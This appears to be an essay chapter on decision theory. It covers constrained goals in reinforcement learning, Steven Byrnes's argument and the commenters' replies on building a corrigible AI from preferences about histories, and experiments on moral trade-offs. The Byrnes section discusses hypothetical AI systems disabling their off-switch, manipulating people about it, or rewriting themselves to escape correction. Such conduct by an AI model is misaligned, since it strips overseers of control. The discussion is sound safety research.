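Some formal languages score whole histories without breaking them into steps. Linear temporal logic, for example, can express statements such as "every promise is eventually kept", which are true or false of a complete history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this language with several others, and scores a policy by the probability that the statement is true. An agent with the goal "nobody ever gets hurt" would therefore minimize the chance of harm. Someone who only wants to keep that chance below one per cent has a different goal, because she can pursue other things once the risk is low enough.

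A large penalty does not always have the same effect as such a cap. Suppose an agent can either do nothing, which has no benefit and no risk, or perform an act that brings a benefit of 10 but has a 0.02 chance of violating a constraint. The chance of a violation is capped at 0.01. (If it had to be strictly below one per cent, she could still get as close to this limit as she liked.) If she performs the act with probability *q*, the expected benefit is 10*q* and the chance of a violation is 0.02*q*, so the cap requires *q* to be at most 0.5. Her best policy is therefore to toss a fair coin and act only if it lands heads, which gives an expected benefit of 5.

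Now replace the cap with a penalty λ for each violation. The policy's expected utility is

10*q* − 0.02*q*λ = *q*(10 − 0.02λ).

She should always act if λ is below 500 and never act if it is above 500. At exactly 500, every value of *q* gives an expected utility of 0, so always acting is as good as the coin toss, even though it breaks the cap.

Even this tie depends on the size of the benefit. If the benefit rises to 100, the cap still permits her to act only half the time, but the penalty of 500 no longer restrains her:

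| | Chance of violation | Benefit 10, penalty 500 | Benefit 100, penalty 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.01 | 0 | 45 |
| Always act | 0.02 | 0 | 90 |

The penalty would have to rise to 5,000 to produce another tie. A penalty of a million would keep her within the cap in both cases, but only by stopping her from ever acting, so she would lose the benefit that the cap allows. No fixed penalty reproduces the cap, because a large enough benefit will always outweigh it.

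Like the threshold for shooting a skier, the cap violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with their own example. Making the risk part of the outcome doesn't help much here, because a penalty for any act with a risk above 0.01 would also rule out the coin toss, which leads to the same risky act whenever the coin lands heads.

To benefit from her policy, she has to apply the cap once, before she tosses the coin, and then stick to the result, like the mother who refused to toss again for the treat. Once the coin has landed heads, the act has a 0.02 chance of a violation, which is over the cap. If she applies the cap again at that point, she must toss again, and she will keep tossing until the coin lands tails and she does nothing.

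An agent can still pursue a cap. Skalse and Abate mention existing algorithms for maximising one reward subject to a limit on another, and for some risk-sensitive and modal goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list constrained, lexical and satisficing goals among those that go beyond ordinary rewards. They also describe recent work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a running total within a certain range. These agents have definite goals and can plan for them without maximising an ordinary sum of rewards.

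### Byrnes on preferences about more than the future

AI safety researchers disagree about which of these kinds of goal a very capable agent could have. Steven Byrnes argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that its preferences need not be only about future states, meaning how the world is after a course of action has ended, or long after. Its preferences may also depend on anything else, including what happens along the way. Like the hiker who wanted the walk, a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another may be getting what he wants, if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

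Byrnes asks whether an AI system could be corrigible, meaning it would let people switch it off or change its goals. It wouldn't disable the switch, press it or manipulate anyone into pressing it, and it would repair the switch if it broke. He doubts that preferences about future states alone can produce this behaviour. An AI that wanted people to *end up* in control could take control away from them now and return it much later, which a preference for people to *remain* in control would rule out.

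He therefore sketches an AI that gives each plan two scores, one for how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and one for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the scores, perhaps by a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. He compares this AI to people, who have both goals for the future and preferences about how they get there, and can still invent rocket engines.

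If the scores are combined in a weighted average and the paperclip score has no upper limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any loss of human control. To prevent this, the designer would need to limit that score or use something like a cap or a lexical ordering. Byrnes allows for this by saying the combination might be "something more complicated".

He considers several objections. One is that the AI might rewrite its own program to stop being corrigible. He replies that any such plan would score low on keeping people in control, though he admits that this doesn't cover changes the AI makes by accident. Another objection is that the AI would produce fewer paperclips than one that cared about nothing else, which he accepts as a consequence of having any other value. He has no full answer to how the AI would learn what "in control" means and apply it in strange situations, but he knows of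 no argument that the problem is insoluble.

One commenter objected that preferences about histories are still preferences about consequences, and that being *able* to switch off an AI depends on what would happen if you tried. If the AI prefers histories in which you press the switch and it turns off to those in which you press it and it stays on, it may have a reason to manipulate you into pressing the switch or leaving it alone, since its preference only requires the two events to match. Another commenter similarly argued that corrigibility is a property of an AI's policy, because it depends on what the AI would do in many possible cases.

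Byrnes replied that we could rank every history by how corrigible the AI is in it, with histories where it manipulates people or disables the switch near the bottom. The first commenter agreed that this would stay within consequentialism, but saw a problem if the ranking depends on how the AI reasons. A history might rank highly because the AI in it follows a simple rule. But an AI that searches through all its possible strategies and adopts the rule because it leads to a high-ranking history reasons differently from the AI in that history. Similarly, someone who stays loyal to a friend only because he calculated that loyalty scores highest may lack the kind of loyalty she values.

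In later comments on the post, a reader pointed out that earlier papers on corrigibility had already used utility functions over histories, so using them could not by itself be the missing step. Byrnes acknowledged that he had overlooked this, but thought that leading researchers still expected powerful AI systems to care only about the distant future. Another critic asked him to write "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function, at least for a toy environment. The critic argued that if the concept was incoherent, the part of the AI pursuing paperclips would exploit the part pursuing human control, and the goal of making paperclips would largely determine the result.

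Byrnes answered that a concept can be vague and still coherent. People pursue goals such as going to a football game, which involve present acts, later acts and expectations about both, though nobody can define these goals mathematically. He said he had meant only to rebut the claim that this line of research was bound to fail, and had become somewhat more sceptical of it himself.

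## How people choose when acts and procedures matter

So far we have stipulated Abe's judgements, but experiments can show how well real people's judgements fit together. When someone's answers don't fit a utility function, we may need to describe the outcomes in more detail, one of the conditions may really fail, or the person may have clicked the wrong button.

### Civilians and soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Conventional fighting kills only soldiers. Bombing kills civilians but makes the enemy surrender sooner, so fewer people die in total. In one version, six million soldiers will die if the country doesn't bomb, and every four civilians it kills save about six soldiers. Unlike the trolley problem,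 this case allows compromise, because the country can kill some civilians to save some, but not all, of the soldiers.

Each participant answered 21 of these questions twice. The questions varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number of soldiers each civilian death would save (from 1.17 to 7). In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Overall, 71 per cent of participants compromised at least once.

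To check for consistency, the study used the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a chain of someone's choices implies that *x* is at least as good as *y*, no other choice of hers may imply that *y* is better than *x*. Suppose a woman answers two of the questions as follows:

- Six million soldiers are at risk, and each civilian death saves two of them. She would kill three million civilians and save every soldier. She could have let one million civilians and four million soldiers die instead.
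- Seven million soldiers are at risk, and each civilian death saves three and a half. She would let one million civilians and four million soldiers die. She could have killed two million civilians and saved every soldier.

Her first answer implies that three million civilian deaths are at least as good as the mixed result, and her second implies that the mixed result is at least as good as two million deaths. No utility function that ranks two million deaths above three million can fit both answers.

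With 21 questions, a person can violate the axiom up to 152 times. The results for the round with unwilling civilians and conscripts were:

| | No violations | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated people who are consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Simulated people who copy a random participant's answer to each question | about 0% | 45 |
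| Simulated people who answer at random | about 0% | 61 |

The most useful comparison is with the simulated people who have copied answers. They respond to the number of lives at stake just as the participants do on average, but they contradict themselves dozens of times. Most real participants must therefore have had something like a stable ranking.

Let *c* be the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved. With one parameter rounded, the function that best fits the average answers is

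*v* = √(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*),

where *α* is the weight on civilians. It was 0.61 when nobody had chosen the war. In the version with six million soldiers, this function recommends killing about two million civilians to save about three million soldiers. The weight rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. A function of the numbers alone can't fit all these answers, but it can if we treat a volunteer's death and a conscript's death as different outcomes. Few people would call that difference irrelevant.

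The study provides less evidence about constraints like Abe's. Participants judged what a country should do, not what they should do themselves, and every result was certain, so their answers support only an ordinal function. 367 participants gave the same extreme answer every time. Those who always spared the civilians may believe in an absolute ban, or they may think one civilian is worth more than seven soldiers. Their answers can't distinguish these views because no question weighed more than seven soldiers against each civilian.

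The psychologist Joshua Greene has a different theory of such judgements, in which an emotional alarm forbids harming bystanders while conscious reasoning counts the lives. He responded that his theory allows for compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that it can't explain why the compromises are consistent. According to Guzmán and colleagues, conscious reasoning couldn't produce this consistency, because people would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But someone who always spares half the civilians also satisfies the axiom, apart from rounding, without having to remember anything, because her answers maximise *c* × *s*. The average participant didn't follow this rule, but the rule shows that people's choices can fit a utility function without any hidden system that maximises it.

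### The same question in other words

People who are consistent within one task may contradict themselves when the task changes. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants in total. They found that people's ranking of two acts can reverse when researchers ask for it in a different way that should be equivalent.

Something similar happens with fairness. Exley and Kessler (2020), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, had more than 3,300 people divide payoffs that came in several parts, such as large and small tokens. Many participants equalised only one part, although they could easily have added the parts together, so their choices depended on whether they were asked about large tokens or small ones. In the simplest setting, equalising only one part was 63 to 83 per cent as common as equalising the total.

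We could make these choices fit a utility function by including the wording of the question in the outcome, but that would distinguish outcomes by an arbitrary detail. It is more natural to say that these people have no single ranking of the outcomes. An adviser would then have to ask which answer they stand by after seeing both.

Other inconsistencies look more like noise. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested whether 28 people's moral preferences were transitive. Each person's choices fitted a single transitive ranking with some random error, but a model that allowed only a little error fitted poorly. With so few people and so much room for error, this is weak evidence that moral preferences are transitive, though it gives no reason to think they are circular.

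### Gifts that may never arrive

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, varied the chance that a decision would have any effect, to separate concern for an act from concern for its results. Participants decided how much of a sum of money to give to charity and sealed their decision in an envelope. They knew in advance the probability that the experimenters would shred the envelope unopened. If that happened, the charity received a fixed amount instead, and nobody else would learn what the participant had decided.

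Let *p* be the chance that the experimenters open the envelope. For a donor who cares only about results, the expected utility of giving *d* is

*p* × *u*(result of giving *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(fixed result).

The second term doesn't depend on her gift, and *p* multiplies the first term without changing which gift makes it largest, so she should give the same amount for every *p* above zero. (This follows from stochastic dominance, the principle that Tarsney applied to promises, without expected utility theory.) A donor who cares only about the act should also give the same amount whatever *p* is, because she makes the same decision whether or not anyone opens the envelope.

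Someone who cares about both may respond to *p*. Suppose a woman has $10. Considering only the results, she would most like to give $2, but she feels that the decent thing is to decide on $5. If her utility falls with the square of the distance from each target, she chooses *d* to maximise

−*p*(*d* − 2)² − (*d* − 5)².

Her best gift is (2*p* + 5)/(*p* + 1), which is $3.50 if the envelope is certain to be opened and about $4.73 if the chance is one in ten. The gift grows as *p* falls because giving costs her less on average, while she values the decision to be generous just as much.

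In the laboratory, participants became 50 per cent more generous as their decisions became more hypothetical. In an online version, where the experimenters could see every decision, the increase was 33 per cent. Chen and Schonger reported an increase of 50 to 85 per cent in an earlier draft, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and Schonger see a similar pattern among potential bone marrow donors. People from ethnic groups whose members are more likely to be called on to donate are less likely to sign up. But these people may also differ in other ways, whereas in the experiment the experimenters assigned the probabilities.

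Chen and Schonger tested whether donors wanted the charity to receive a certain amount on average, as someone with Diamond's view of fairness might. In one treatment, the charity received the whole sum if the envelope was shredded, so a donor with such a target should give less as shredding becomes more likely. They report that the data rule out this motive, along with other concerns about fair chances.

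A donor might also want to think of herself as generous, a motive that is hard to distinguish from caring about the act. Shredding the envelope hides her decision from everyone else but not from her, and a low *p* lets her see herself as generous at little expected cost.

On either reading, the donor can still maximise expected utility. The woman with $10 has a utility of −(*d* − 2)² − (*d* − 5)² if the envelope is opened and −(*d* − 5)² if it isn't, and she maximises the average of the two. Her utility has to depend on what she decided as well as who got the money, and the broad meaning of "outcome" allows this.

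### Lies, bribes and trolleys

The woman with $10 also had her own money at stake. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) removed self-interest from most of their experiments, which they ran online with 593 people, mainly students. Participants first chose between a €15 donation to a children's cancer charity and €2 for another participant. When nothing else was involved, 93 per cent chose the donation. Participants then faced versions in which they could get the better result only by doing something objectionable.

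One version adapts a game that Uri Gneezy introduced in 2005 to study lying. A sender tells a receiver which of two options will pay the receiver more, and the receiver, who has no other information, picks one. In Gneezy's game, senders weighed their own payoff against the receiver's. In this version, the sender gains nothing, but the charity gets €15 only if the receiver picks the option that pays the receiver nothing. More than 90 per cent of receivers follow the message, so the sender can be fairly sure that lying will secure the donation, but it costs the receiver €2.

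In other versions, participants had to bribe someone who controlled a larger donation, or anonymously endorse the statement "I support the destruction of the environment." In another, earlier players had already destroyed the donation. Participants could still choose the option that would have preserved it, but this achieved nothing and cost a stranger €2.

Across the six main tasks, between 20 per cent (bribery) and 44 per cent (the statement about the environment) of participants chose the principled option even though it had the worse result. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. When Bénabou and colleagues reversed the payoffs for a separate group of 122 people, so that the principled option also had the better result, between 88 and 96 per cent chose it.

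The tasks included a trolley problem with real lives. A donation of €380 pays for the treatment of five tuberculosis patients in India, one of whom would otherwise be expected to die. Participants could leave this donation in place or redirect it to another state, where it would be tripled and save three lives. Some participants' choices had a one in ten chance of being carried out. About a quarter refused to redirect the donation, and the share was the same when the choice was hypothetical.

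Refusing to kill in a trolley problem doesn't always reflect a constraint. As *Decisions in moral dilemmas* points out, people may doubt that the large man's body would stop the trolley. But someone who only counts lives should push him to save five people if the chance of success is above 20 per cent, so only strong doubts would explain a refusal. Such doubts are also less likely in the tuberculosis version, where participants read how the charity's figures were calculated.

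Participants' choices in one task only weakly predicted their choices in another. Refusing to redirect the donation correlated only weakly with telling the truth in the lying game (0.16), and almost nobody took the principled option in five or more of the six tasks. By contrast, the amount people gave away in one standard test of generosity predicted their behavior in others, with correlations from 0.2 to 0.65.

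The participants could still have utility functions despite these low correlations. If a person gives lying a large penalty and bribery a small one, a single function with two separate weights will fit her choices. But such functions are harder to build, because we can't predict how Abe will feel about bribes from his attitude to promises. Some of the low correlations may also be due to noise, since each participant made only one yes-or-no choice in most tasks.

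### Fair before the draw and fair after it

The mother in Machina's example tossed a coin to decide who got a treat and refused to toss again. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports that most people in a similar position do the opposite, based on experiments with 702 people in San Diego. In each round, two poor Kenyan families shared 20 lottery tickets, and the family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer handed out ten tickets unevenly, and the participant distributed the other ten.

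When the computer gives all its tickets to family A, most people give all of theirs to family B, so that each family has an even chance. They then learn that one of their own tickets has won, but not which one, and may redistribute them. Family A can now win only if they give it some of their tickets, and most people switch to five each. If they always do this, family A wins three quarters of the time and family B one quarter.

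Participants in the group that had seen only choices made before the draw changed 68 per cent of their decisions when they were unexpectedly allowed to. Across the four main groups, the most common pattern was to equalise the overall chances first and then split the winning batch evenly (44 per cent). Only 17 per cent of decisions followed the mother's example of equalising the chances and sticking to the result.

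Someone who doesn't mind which family wins could make all these choices without inconsistency. To rule this out, Andreoni and colleagues offered some participants a larger prize if they gave all their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants refused an extra ten cents in three quarters of cases and an extra $5 in nearly half, so most of them cared how they divided the tickets.

They may have been changing their minds in a way they would regret, in which case they should have wanted to prevent it. In another group, 72 people made several decisions that they could revise, and then could give up later chances to revise. They gave up these chances 41 per cent of the time and insisted on keeping them 30 per cent of the time. But the people who gave them up most often had never revised anything, and perhaps didn't want to answer twice. Those who had switched from equal chances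 to an even split both times kept the chance to revise more than half the time and gave it up only 17 per cent of the time.

Another 46 people had to say in advance what should happen if one of their tickets won. In most of their plans (57 per cent), they chose an even split. Regret can't explain this, since nothing had happened yet. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly follow a simple rule of treating the families equally whenever there is something to divide. When explaining their choices, many participants who switched said they had used the same reasoning both times, and none mentioned a conflict.

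This is harder to fit to a utility function than the mother's behaviour, which we can represent by including the history of the toss in the outcome. A participant's tickets matter only if one of them wins, so when she hands them out, she is already deciding who should hold them in that case. When she then writes a plan for the same case, she decides differently. A utility function could match both decisions only by distinguishing between two descriptions of the same plan.

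Some of this may be confusion, because people often find it hard to combine probabilities. But a simpler version of the experiment, in which participants split a prize instead of tickets, produced similar results. Andreoni and colleagues suggest the same pattern may appear in public policy. Voters might think it fair to offer everyone health insurance at a fair price before they fall ill, and later think it fair to protect those who turned it down, which gives people less reason to buy insurance.

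### Refusing to trade

Some people refuse to put a price on certain values. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) observe that people typically resist trading sacred values, such as those connected with religion or ethnic identity, for material benefits. This resistance suggests, but does not prove, that these values have absolute priority, which would violate continuity.

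Brain scans offer some support for the idea that people don't weigh costs and benefits in these cases. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* studied supporters of the militant group Lashkar-et-Taiba as they decided how far they would go for various causes. A brain region associated with deliberate control was less active when the cause was sacred. But *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, warns that this study and a similar one chose participants for their extreme views, so the findings may not apply to other people.

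Even for these participants, a quick refusal doesn't imply an infinite value. A father might turn down $10 for his daughter's favourite toy without calculating anything, yet sell it to pay for her operation. Refusing money, however much, doesn't by itself violate continuity either, because continuity concerns chances. If a man won't sell his family's burial ground at any price, we would have to test whether he violates continuity by offering him something he wants together with a small chance of losing the land. One acceptance would show that the land's value to him isn't absolute, but no series of refusals could prove that it is, because a large enough finite value could explain a refusal at any particular chance.

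The shredded envelopes provide some evidence of this kind, though about a less serious duty. If a donor's duty to give took absolute priority over the results, she would give the same amount however likely the envelope was to be opened. Donors who gave less when the envelope was more likely to be opened must have been trading the duty against the money.

People may also refuse a trade because of what they would infer about themselves from accepting it. Bénabou and colleagues cite models in which even people who care only about consequences treat some values as sacred, because they want to maintain a moral identity. Such a person could refuse to name a price for a stranger's life and still drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because accepting the drive's small risk to strangers doesn't feel like putting a price on a life.
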